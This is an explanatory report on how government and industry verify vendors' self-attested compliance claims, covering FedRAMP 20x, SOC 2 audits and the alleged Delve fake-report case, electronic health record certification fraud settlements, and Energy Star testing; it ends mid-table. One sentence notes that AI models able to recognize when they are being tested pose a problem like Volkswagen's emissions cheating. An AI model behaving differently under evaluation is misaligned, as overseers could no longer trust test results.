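FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers in the summer of 2026 under a single set of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the program now grants "certifications" and that providers must file quarterly reports to keep them. Agencies still issue their own authorizations to operate. Lettered classes replace the old levels. Class B is roughly equivalent to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High, while Class A is a new entry level.

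As of November 3, 2026, FedRAMP had issued seven Class A certifications under the full rules and one Class C certification, to the AI search company Perplexity, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Another 12 Class B and 14 Class C certifications, including one for OpenAI's ChatGPT, dated from the pilots, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the older Rev5 process on June 11, 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028.

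Class A is the least demanding level. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, a provider can qualify with a recent SOC 2 report and answers on seven security indicators. A prior assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized firm is optional. The provider remains responsible for the accuracy of its entire application, including material from other firms, and FedRAMP no longer lets assessors apply on a provider's behalf. These rules should make it harder for a provider to blame its assessor for a false statement.

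### What automated checks would catch and miss

Automated checks are good at detecting false or outdated claims about things a computer can measure. They are much weaker when the provider has misunderstood the requirement or left something out.

| Kind of wrong claim | Example | Would an automated check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work counted as done | Half the staff still have no login tokens | Yes, if the script counts every account |
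| A claim that has lapsed | An update switches off logging on some servers | Yes, usually within days |
| A careless signature | Nobody looked to see whether backups run | Yes, if someone writes the check |
| A misread standard | An approved algorithm runs in an unvalidated module | Only if the author of the script understood the rule |
| A narrow scope | Support staff keep customer files on unlisted laptops | No |
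| A fact about people | Engineers in another country maintain the service | Rarely |
| Fraud | Someone edits the script so that it always reports a pass | Only if the assessor examines the script |

Scope is probably the most common weakness. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, of which 940 are in its main login system and have tokens. The other 60 use only passwords and are on an old server missing from the inventory. The script reports 100 percent every three days, but the true figure is 94 percent. The regular results might even make agencies more confident than a written statement would. An assessor could find the 60 accounts by looking for systems missing from the inventory, but nothing in the script's output would prompt that search.

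In Hillmer's case, software could have checked most of the controls that prosecutors say were missing. A live count of hardware tokens or a test of whether logs reached a central collection point would have been much harder to fake than an old diagram. The company could still have faked the results, because it would have written the script and chosen which systems it covered, but someone would have had to tamper with working software for months. That probably takes more helpers and leaves more evidence than a false description in a document.

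Automation would have helped less with GCC High. Microsoft could have tested encryption on every connection it had mapped, but the reviewers were worried about the connections it had not shown them. A script would have revealed the engineers in China only if someone had thought to check where people with access lived and had linked that check to reliable staff records.

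## SOC 2 reports

Large companies routinely ask software vendors for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report before signing a contract, and FedRAMP's new entry level accepts a recent one as part of a cloud provider's application. In the report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's safeguards under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants. Only licensed accounting firms can issue the report, and the vendor pays for it.

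### What the accountant gives an opinion on

The vendor writes much of its own SOC 2 report. It describes its system, lists its controls and signs management's assertion, a self-attestation that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The accountant tests the controls, records each test and its result, and gives an opinion. A clean or "unqualified" opinion means the accountant found no serious problem. Otherwise the accountant can qualify the opinion, reject the vendor's claims outright or decline to give an opinion.

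The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add any of the other four. The criteria are goals, unlike the requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and the vendor picks its own controls to meet them. The AICPA suggests "points of focus" for each goal, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor does not need a control for every one. Two vendors with clean reports can therefore have different safeguards, and buyers have no score for comparing them.

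A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. In a Type 2 report, the accountant lists any failures as exceptions. Suppose a vendor promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, and one of the 25 cases the accountant checks took nine days. The accountant records the exception and decides whether it is serious enough to affect the opinion. Many exceptions are not, so a report with a clean opinion can still list failed tests.

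Vendors leave some controls to the customer. A vendor can protect its servers well and still let in a customer's former employee if the customer never closes that person's account. The report lists these duties, and the accountant's opinion assumes that customers carry them out.

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a vendor's own description and choice of controls, for one period. Vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", which wrongly suggests that they passed an assessment against a fixed standard. A vendor can have a SOC 2 report even if the accountant's opinion was qualified.

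### Reading a clean report

A hypothetical payroll software company has a Type 2 report with a clean opinion and no exceptions. The report covers April 1 to September 30, and a buyer reads it the following March.

| What the report contains | What the buyer still does not know |
|---|---|
| The scope is the main payroll application | Whether the reporting add-on the buyer also wants is secure |
| Only the security criteria apply | Whether the vendor could restore service after an outage, or uses personal data properly |
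| The period ended on September 30 | What has changed in the five months since |
| Administrators use multifactor authentication | Whether other staff do |
| The vendor paid for a penetration test (a simulated attack) | What the testers found and whether the vendor fixed it |
| No incidents occurred, so the accountant could not test the response plan | Whether the plan works |
| The vendor's cloud host is outside the report | Whether the host has its own clean report |
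| The accountant checked 25 of 140 departures and found no late account closures | How the vendor handled the other 115 |

The last row does not rule out late cases. If the vendor had been late in seven of the 140 cases, a random sample of 25 would miss all seven about one time in four. A buyer worried about the five uncovered months can ask for a "bridge letter", in which the vendor states that nothing important has changed, but this is another self-attestation.

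These gaps come from what a SOC 2 report covers, not from dishonest vendors or careless accountants. A buyer who reads past the opinion can see most of them.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup whose software is meant to get companies through compliance audits quickly, of producing fake SOC 2 reports for hundreds of companies. Delve was founded in 2023, went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. It denies the accusations, which were still unproven in May 2026 (Chio, 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*).

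*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) was written by someone who worked for one of the startup's customers and compared notes with people at others. By this account, hundreds of customers received an email in late December 2025 about a Google spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public. The spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports, which someone copied before Delve closed access.

DeepDelver also said that Delve gave customers ready-made policies, a default list of risks and minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that a public "trust page" listed a customer's safeguards before the customer had done any work. By this account, DeepDelver's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long, then used them to answer buyers' questionnaires. If this is true, some of Delve's customers also knew that their claims were false.

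#### What the text search found

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for a different standard. DeepDelver searched the SOC 2 reports for distinctive sentences. One about scanning devices for malware appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. Chio and others describe 493 of the reports as "nearly identical", but DeepDelver counted reports that shared a particular sentence and did not measure how similar whole reports were.

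The shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud. They came from the system description, the vendor's part of the report, and a software company may legitimately help its customers write this section from a template. The accountant's part should vary more because it records what the accountant found at each company.

In all 259 leaked Type 2 drafts, the accountant's conclusion on each of four controls was that it could not be tested because the relevant event had not happened. One of these events was a significant change in key staff. If each company had a 90 percent chance of going three months without one, the chance that all 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. In every draft, the conclusion on cyber insurance was about incidents instead of insurance and was missing the same word.

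DeepDelver reported two things that make it harder to believe that these drafts merely contained placeholder text, which the accountants would replace after doing their tests. Some drafts already contained test results and a final opinion before the customer had filled in its company description. The finished report of one customer, Ziina, matched its draft except for the accountant's digital signature. DeepDelver wrote that other customers' reports matched too, but showed only a few comparisons. A systematic comparison of drafts with finished reports would be much stronger evidence than the 493 figure.

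Other details suggest that a script generated the drafts. Nonsense test entries such as "sdf" in the spreadsheet reappeared in the reports, and a small grammatical correction appeared in all the drafts from August 2025 onward. They support the claim that Delve used a template, but they do not show what the accountants did before signing. The accountants' own files would be the best evidence of that, because they should record whom the accountants interviewed and which samples they tested.

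### Delve's denial and what followed

Soon after the December email, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the email's claims were false and that their audit reports remained valid. He said human error had exposed the document. After the March article, the company said it did not issue reports and independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates and said customers could choose their own auditors.

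In an April 3 video, Delve's founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about ‘fake compliance’* reported that the accuser published more alleged evidence shortly after the founder's long denial, which also promised changes.

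In an article published after the December leak and quoted by DeepDelver, Delve claimed that "no two audit reports are the same". Delve later attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. These claims fit poorly together, though both could be literally true if the reports differed only in details such as company names and diagrams. In that case, the first claim would have done little to reassure customers.

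Y Combinator asked Delve to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, while one of Delve's founders described the departure as "parting ways". An investor can act on lost trust without establishing fraud, so the decision is weak evidence that the allegations are true. Neither IANS in March nor Chio in May mentioned a criminal charge, a regulator's finding or action against an accountant's license.

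Delve's customers had to act before anyone had established the facts. IANS, a security research and advisory firm, recommended that they compare their reports' conclusions with how their security actually worked, and treat a control as unproven where the two differed. It also advised them to get written confirmation that the auditors had designed and run their own tests, and to narrow or withdraw security claims they had made to their own customers or regulators. Three Delve customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, said they were moving to rival platforms.

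LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to AI models, said it would redo its certifications with another platform, Vanta, and an independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. It had recently suffered a malware incident. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that Mercor, which supplies AI training data, confirmed a breach through an attack on LiteLLM. One lawsuit over that breach names Delve as a defendant. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* identified Context AI as another Delve customer that had a security incident.

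These incidents do not show that the reports were false. If 2 percent of software companies disclosed an incident in a year, about ten of every 500 Delve customers would do so even if their audits were genuine. A genuine audit might also have missed the weaknesses the attackers used, or those weaknesses might have been outside its scope.

### Who checks the accountants

The AICPA writes the standards, state boards license accountants, and the SEC gets involved when public companies are affected. Oliver, an accountant, asks in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* who provides oversight when private companies rely on the reports. The main check is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. The AICPA requires one every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025).

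Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 public peer review records and identified 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports.

| Peer review status, March 2026 | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass, made public | 193 | 73.9% |
| Result hidden | 31 | 11.9% |
| Last review more than three years old | 17 | 6.5% |
| Never reviewed | 9 | 3.4% |
| Passed with deficiencies | 7 | 2.7% |
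| Failed | 4 | 1.5% |

Of the 204 SOC 2 firms with a recent public rating, 11 (about 5 percent) fell short of a clean pass, compared with 15 percent of all accounting firms with public ratings. SOC 2 firms therefore look better than the profession as a whole, but the comparison is less certain because another 31 firms' results are not public. If all 31 had fallen short, the SOC 2 figure would be 18 percent. However, results are confidential by default, so keeping one private is not much of a warning sign.

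Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a compliance platform that competes with Delve and recommends auditors to its customers. The company benefits when buyers worry about auditors, but the records are public and the method is clear enough for others to repeat.

The larger problem is that these ratings apply to firms, so one that signs 500 reports a year counts the same as one that signs five. The table therefore does not show what share of reports are sound. Reviewers also examine the accountant's files rather than the vendor's systems. A new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrolls or should have enrolled. At 30 reports a month, it could issue 540 before that review was due.

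The AICPA has since tightened these peer reviews, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. In May 2026, the AICPA told reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can look normal on its own. If reviewers see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may compare several engagements, often about five. When the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the engagements count as "nonconforming". From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early.

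Comparing five reports should easily catch a firm that copies all of them, but it works less well on a firm that copies only some. If a firm copied 30 percent of its reports, five chosen at random would include two or more copies only 47 percent of the time. A reviewer who chose the fastest and cheapest engagements would do better.

The AICPA was evidently worried about more than one company, since the guidance does not name Delve and the AICPA had published an article about "fast and easy" SOC reports in February, a month before DeepDelver's. It is also revising the standards. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that a draft is open for comment until January 15, 2027, and *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a separate proposal on how vendors describe their systems. Clearer descriptions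 could help buyers with scope, but they would not stop an accountant from signing without testing, which is a matter for peer reviewers and state boards.

The AICPA has also partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

### How far the Delve case applies to other reports

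Defenders of SOC 2 can argue that Delve's alleged process was unlike an ordinary audit. A reputable firm designs its own tests, asks for evidence, questions staff and writes its own conclusions. DeepDelver, who has worked with several other compliance platforms and audit firms, has never heard of another platform writing the accountant's conclusions. The leaked drafts also came from a single company, and by DeepDelver's estimate nearly all its customers had used one of two audit firms over the previous six months. The drafts are therefore not a random sample of SOC 2 reports, just as the False Claims Act cases are not a random sample of defense contractors.

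Critics see a wider problem. Chio, who runs a vendor-risk company, argues that competition on speed and price has been weakening audits for years. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, from the accounting firm Boulay, calls the risks structural. In a 2026 press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment*, the security company RISCPoint compared the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. All three have services to sell to worried buyers. The AICPA has more to lose from such a statement, but its vice president for ethics and firm quality, Carl Mayes, said that "some firms are leaning too heavily" on outside platforms, without saying how many.

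This case offers some evidence about how faulty SOC 2 reports are detected, but it can't establish their error rate. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies received copied reports and passed them to their own customers, and a misconfigured spreadsheet exposed the practice before any peer reviewer or buyer did. Financial auditing has had similar trouble even with a government-backed inspector. Oliver points to BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the SEC accused of fabricating audit documentation in more than 1,500 filings. The inspector for public company audits had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it examined, but the firm faced minimal consequences for years.

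Buyers may do little to catch bad reports. DeepDelver's employer found that "quite a few" large customers never looked at its report, which fits what the Danish interview study found. Other customers asked for the penetration test report, which did not exist because Delve had said an automated scan was enough. The employer could not answer many of their questions honestly and lost several deals. Asking for one or two documents mentioned in the SOC 2 report takes a buyer little effort, and by this account it exposed problems that were not apparent from the auditor's signed report.

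## Electronic health record systems

In 2017 federal auditors published an error rate from a random sample of self-attestations by doctors who had received government money for using electronic health record software. Nobody has published such a rate for defense contractors' scores, the secure software form or SOC 2 reports. The companies that made the health record software had also made claims to get it certified, and the Justice Department later accused several of them of deceiving the certifiers.

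### Paying doctors to use certified software

Congress created the program in the 2009 economic stimulus law. From 2011, Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, paid doctors and hospitals that adopted certified record software and made "meaningful use" of it. Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, ran a parallel program. A doctor who started in 2011 could collect up to $43,720 from Medicare over five years. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors who could not show meaningful use.

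Each payment depended on claims by both the software maker and the doctor. The maker attested that its product met the health department's criteria, and an accredited outside body tested it. Then the doctor reported online that he or she had used the product as required, which meant meeting every measure on a core list and five of ten on an optional list. Some measures were percentages, such as sending more than 40 percent of eligible prescriptions electronically, and the software supplied much of the data for them. Others were single tasks, such as analyzing the practice's security risks or producing one list of patients with a particular condition. Doctors had to keep supporting records for six years, but officials looked at few of them.

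### A random sample of doctors' claims

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) covers $6.1 billion that Medicare paid to 250,470 professionals between May 2011 and June 2014. Physicians, dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and chiropractors could qualify. The auditors checked the records behind the claims of 100 randomly selected recipients and found that 14 had received money they did not qualify for.

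Those 14 had received $291,222 improperly, an average of $2,912 for each of the 100 people in the sample. Multiplying that average by 250,470 gives the auditors' estimate of $729 million in wrong payments, or 12 percent of the money. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, and its 90 percent confidence interval is $402 million to $1,056 million. The share of professionals who failed is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 22 percent.

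The auditors left out professionals whom Medicare's audit contractor had already examined, and 54 who were under investigation. Medicare aimed its own audits at the riskiest areas, so the excluded professionals probably had more errors than average. The 14 percent figure may therefore be somewhat too low for the program as a whole.

| Why the claim failed | Professionals | Improper payments |
|---|---|---|
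| No adequate records for at least one measure | 12 | $253,622 |
| Used 90 days of patient data where the rules required a full year | 1 | $11,760 |
| Had under 20 percent of patient visits at a site with certified software, where the rules required 50 percent | 1 | $25,840 |

Of the 12 with inadequate records, six could not produce a security risk assessment, four could not show that they had made a patient list, and three lacked the patient data behind their figures. One had two of these problems.

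### Missing records and false claims

A doctor who had not kept the records had broken the rules and was not entitled to the money, but may still have done the work. Producing a patient list could take a few minutes, and a doctor who did it in 2012 might easily not have saved a copy. The six missing security assessments are more suspicious, because such an assessment is normally a written document. Even so, the auditors established that a claim was wrong in only two of the 14 cases. The other 12 doctors' claims may have been true or false, so between 2 and 14 of the failures involved a false claim.

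Good records do not prove that a claim is true. If the software miscalculates a percentage, the doctor's printout will still match the claim, and an auditor who compares the two will find nothing wrong. Some of the 86 doctors who passed may have reported miscalculated percentages without knowing it.

All 19 defense contractors in the Pentagon's audits fell short, a far worse result than the doctors', but the comparison is unfair to the contractors because they had to meet 110 security controls. The doctors' core requirements included only one security measure, which caused more failures than any other measure.

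The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which ran the program, agreed to recover the $291,222 and to fix the payment system, which had separately overpaid $2.3 million to people who switched between the Medicare and Medicaid programs. It only partly agreed to look for the rest of the $729 million and to review a random sample of later claims, saying it already ran risk-based audits, including some before payment. The HHS Office of Inspector General replied that those audits were not catching errors like these.

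CMS had a reasonable case against reviewing everyone. Each review would have recovered $2,912 on average, so reviewing everyone would have lost money if a review cost more than that. But randomly sampling a few hundred cases a year would have cost little and let CMS see whether the error rate was falling, which it could not learn from targeted audits.

### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

In May 2017, a few weeks before the audit came out, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest makers of health record software, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a False Claims Act suit. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* gives the government's account of how the product passed its certification test.

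Certified software had to handle standardized drug codes, so that a prescription written in one system would mean the same thing in another. This requires looking up each drug a doctor chooses in a complete database. The certification test used 16 codes. According to the government, eClinicalWorks typed those 16 codes directly into its software instead of building the lookup. The software would therefore have handled every drug in the test correctly, but lacked the lookup needed for other drugs that doctors prescribed.

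If the full database had held 10,000 codes and the product contained only the 16 on the test list, a tester who picked one code at random would have had a 99.8 percent chance of choosing one that was missing. Lengthening the fixed list would have helped much less, because a company that can type in 16 known codes can also type in 500.

Testing randomly chosen codes also provides evidence about codes the tester never tries. A product missing 5 percent of the codes would pass a test of 16 random codes 44 percent of the time, but a test of about 60 would expose the gap 95 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to a fixed list that the vendor knows in advance. Correct results on such a list are good evidence that the product handles other codes only if the vendor did not prepare specifically for the listed ones.

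The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of users' actions, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for drug interactions, and did not let doctors move their data to another vendor's system. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) that the allegations arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques" of very complex software. That description is fair for faults that appeared only in certain situations, since any large program has some, but not for the drug codes, where the government alleged a deliberate shortcut.

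No court ruled on the allegations against eClinicalWorks. The company's chief executive said the settlement recognized that it had "addressed the issues raised", according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. The $155 million also covered alleged kickbacks to customers who promoted the product, so it was not for the certification claims alone.

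### Three more products

The US attorney's office in Vermont, which handled the eClinicalWorks case, had resolved five investigations of record software companies by 2023. Three of the others also involved certification:

- Greenway paid $57.25 million in 2019. The government said it had altered the software it ran in the test so that the certifier would believe the product could use standard clinical vocabulary. In the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, the government also alleged that an earlier version miscalculated how often doctors gave patients a summary of their visit, and that Greenway knew this but left the error in place so that its users would be paid. Many doctors then made false attestations based on the software's figures. Greenway said that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, as Healthcare Innovation's *Greenway Health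 Hit with $57M Fine to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* reported.
- Practice Fusion paid $145 million in 2020. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, it told its certifier that users could export standardized summaries for all their patients, which several versions could not do, and switched the feature off altogether after certification. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company, which accounts for the criminal part of the payment, but the certification claims remained allegations.
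- NextGen paid $31 million in 2023. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* describes an auxiliary product designed only to run the test scripts. The software that customers received allegedly could not record vital signs properly or create complete clinical summaries. NextGen denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid litigation, according to Commins (2023), in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations*.

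These four settlements total about $388 million, compared with roughly $75 million for all 17 cybersecurity settlements. Kickbacks explain part of the difference. Losses in the health record cases were also easier to calculate, because the government could add up the incentive payments to doctors who used each product. Greenway reportedly paid about double the alleged false claims.

The whistleblowers in two of the cases worked outside the vendor, whereas most of those in the cybersecurity cases were insiders. Brendan Delaney, who received about $30 million from the eClinicalWorks settlement, had been a software technician at a New York City health agency. The two NextGen whistleblowers, who received $5.58 million, were health professionals at a facility that used its software. People who work with a product every day can notice what it fails to do, but a defense contractor's customer rarely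 sees the contractor's network.

### Passing a test and having the ability

In all four cases an outside body had tested the product, and the vendor had an incentive to prepare for the test rather than for the doctors who would use it. Stanley Nachimson, a health technology expert quoted in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, compared the eClinicalWorks case with Volkswagen's, in which diesel cars ran their full emissions controls only when software detected a test. AI models that can recognize when they are being tested raise a similar problem.

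The vendors allegedly used different methods, so no single change to the test would have caught them all.

| Vendor | How the product allegedly passed | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | It contained the 16 answers | Codes picked at random on the day |
| Greenway | The company altered the test copy | Testing a copy taken from a customer |
| NextGen | A separate product ran the test scripts | Testing a copy taken from a customer |
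| Practice Fusion | The company misdescribed the export feature, then switched it off | Asking the tester to export records, then repeating the check after certification |

Random questions alone would not have stopped Greenway or NextGen if the altered software could handle them. Testing a customer's copy would not have exposed eClinicalWorks, because the 16 codes would have worked there too. Vendors need to know the criteria in advance to build to them, and a fixed script gives every applicant the same test. But a certifier can publish the criteria and still choose the test questions at random.

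### Changes to certification

The settlements changed the accused companies' practices before they changed the program. eClinicalWorks had to hire an outside organization for five years to review its software quality and report twice a year to the health department's inspector general. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software for free and let them move to a competitor without penalty. Greenway accepted a similar agreement.

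Rules that followed the 21st Century Cures Act added a requirement for testing after certification. Developers must test how well their certified software exchanges data in actual use, according to the *Certification Companion Guide* from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program. This should make it harder to leave a required feature switched off. But the developer designs the tests, runs them and writes the report, so the tests are closer to a detailed self-attestation than to an outside check. In eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing* (2026), for example, the company reports the results of its own 2025 test plan.

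The government has since loosened the rules. In June 2025 ONC announced that it would not fully enforce the testing requirement, and developers no longer had to submit test plans to their certifiers, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. In December 2025 ONC proposed permanently ending the test plans and limiting the results that developers report to a few data-exchange functions.

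The final rule, issued in October 2026, is narrower than the proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). It removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC expects the changes to save $1.5 billion. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026. ONC says it is removing old criteria for software functions to concentrate on modern ways of exchanging data. Hospitals can no longer rely on the certificate for functions dropped from the list, though vendors can no longer falsely certify them.

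The rule also ends a disclosure duty for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. Starting in January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 facts about each tool, including who built it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Vendors reported these facts themselves, but a hospital could have compared them with the tool's results on its own patients.

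There is little evidence on whether certified products now do what their makers claim. The closest evidence is a study by Classen and colleagues, described in For The Record, a health information magazine. It used 2009 to 2018 data from a test that enters made-up patients and prescriptions into hospitals' installed record systems to see whether they warn of dangerous orders. Most of the scenarios came from drug errors that had harmed real patients. The test therefore examines the product in use rather than a copy the vendor has prepared. Results for seven leading vendors were weaker than one expert had expected after a decade of investment. Hospitals can change which warnings appear, so a poor result is not always the vendor's fault. The data end in 2018, a year after the eClinicalWorks settlement, too early to show whether the cases made vendors more careful.

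## Energy Star and accessibility claims under outside test

US agencies also rely on vendors' claims about energy use and accessibility when they buy equipment and software. Outsiders can check these claims more easily than claims about security, because anyone can buy a refrigerator and meter its electricity, or scan a website for images without text descriptions. Investigators tested both the products and the approval process for Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label, and the two tests had very different results.

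### GAO's fictitious products

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy (DOE). By 2009 more than 40,000 models had qualified for the label. Federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried it or that DOE had designated as efficient, and households could claim tax credits or rebates on some of them. For most product types, a maker signed a partnership agreement, filled in a form with the product's energy figures and certified that the figures met the specification.

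GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test of this process. Investigators invented four manufacturers, gave each a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone number, and applied for partnership. The agencies accepted all four within two weeks without calling or visiting any of them. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with invented figures that met the specifications. The agencies approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. Two of the invented firms received purchase requests from real companies.

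One of the 15 fake products that GAO investigators got certified under Energy Star was a gasoline-powered alarm clock. EPA took applications for home electronics through an automated online tool, and staff reviewed a submission only if unusual data triggered a flag. The investigators gave the clock plausible energy figures, which triggered no flag. They also named the model "Black Gold", gave it the dimensions of a small generator and described it as "surprisingly quiet". EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description.

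When staff noticed something odd, they accepted the applicant's word. The invented dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than the best one on Energy Star's list, so staff asked the maker to confirm the figure and accepted an email saying it was correct. The investigators also submitted a room air cleaner, which the company's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The form asked for a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing company. The investigators left it blank and, when asked, replied by email that the product met the safety standard. EPA approved it.

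The program required outside verification for only four of the 20 products.

| Outside verification required | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two rejected products were a ventilating fan and a compact fluorescent bulb. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry testing body, had tested the fan, but officials checked and found that it had not. The air cleaner also needed outside verification, but nobody contacted Underwriters Laboratories, so the requirement had no effect.

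Officials told GAO that a warning about criminal penalties for false statements had some deterrent value. The warning was missing from some forms and cited the wrong title of the US Code on the others.

The 75 percent approval rate does not mean that most Energy Star labels were false, because every applicant in the test was dishonest and GAO did not choose the 20 products at random. GAO also did not test the agencies' checks on products already on sale.

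### Testing real products

Four months before GAO's report came out, EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reported tests of real products with the label, covering 60 models of DVD and audio equipment, computer monitors and printers. The auditors bought two units of each model, and NIST tested them. Of the 120 units, 118 met the specification. The other two, both the same model of printer, failed a requirement on how quickly they went into sleep mode.

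These results are compatible with GAO's. The approval process would have accepted almost anything, but nearly all the makers in the auditors' sample had described their products correctly. The auditors bought models that major retailers stocked, so the sample could not have included a fictitious company with a mailbox and a website.

The auditors also tested 30 units without the label, and 18 of them met the specification too, so buyers learned little from a true claim. The ease of meeting the standard also helps explain why the claims were so accurate. The labeled monitors beat it by 16 to 55 percent, so a maker could measure carelessly and still be right.

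Household appliances did worse. In a pilot program that began in 2010, DOE (2012) had independent laboratories test one unit each of 239 labeled models, and 44 models (18 percent) missed the specification by more than 5 percent. For many of these, DOE then tested up to seven more units. Twelve of the 44 met the specification, and DOE referred 24 (10 percent of all the models) to EPA for further action. It did not retest the other eight, in some cases because they were no longer on sale. Testing only one unit of each model would have made the claims look considerably less accurate than they were.

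Results varied widely by product type. DOE referred 13 of the 77 room air conditioners and four of the 18 freezers, but none of the 19 water heaters. A few products fell far short, including two refrigerators that tested more than 150 percent worse than the specification and also missed the minimum federal standard, which applies with or without the label.

### Third-party certification

EPA and DOE agreed in September 2009, before GAO published its findings, to require laboratory testing. Since January 1, 2011, a maker has had to get each new product certified by an outside body that EPA recognizes, based on tests in an EPA-recognized laboratory. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) explains that the certification bodies must also test, every year and at the makers' expense, a share of the models they have certified. They choose at least half of these models at random and can pick the rest because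 of earlier failures, high sales or a competitor's request. Wherever possible they take the units from shops or warehouses, and they may not let the maker choose them.

The new system greatly increased testing. EPA tested 244 models between 2002 and 2009, but the certification bodies tested 1,218 in 2023 alone, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). EPA disqualified 74 models that year and reported a compliance rate of 94 percent. The rate had been 93 percent in 2012, according to *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (Contracting Business, 2013).

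The 6 percent failure rate in 2023 can't be applied to all labeled products, because only some of the 1,218 tested models were chosen at random. If half were, the failure rate among them could be anywhere from zero, if all 74 failures were targeted models, to 12 percent, if none were. The targeted models probably failed more often, which would put the rate for all labeled products below 6 percent. But disqualifications undercount failures. Makers can dispute a result, and EPA's *2015 Program Compliance CB Webinar* (2015) notes that not every failed test leads to a disqualification.

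Some types of product appear in both the earlier tests and the 2023 results, which allows a rough comparison.

| Products | Failed before the reform | Disqualified in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
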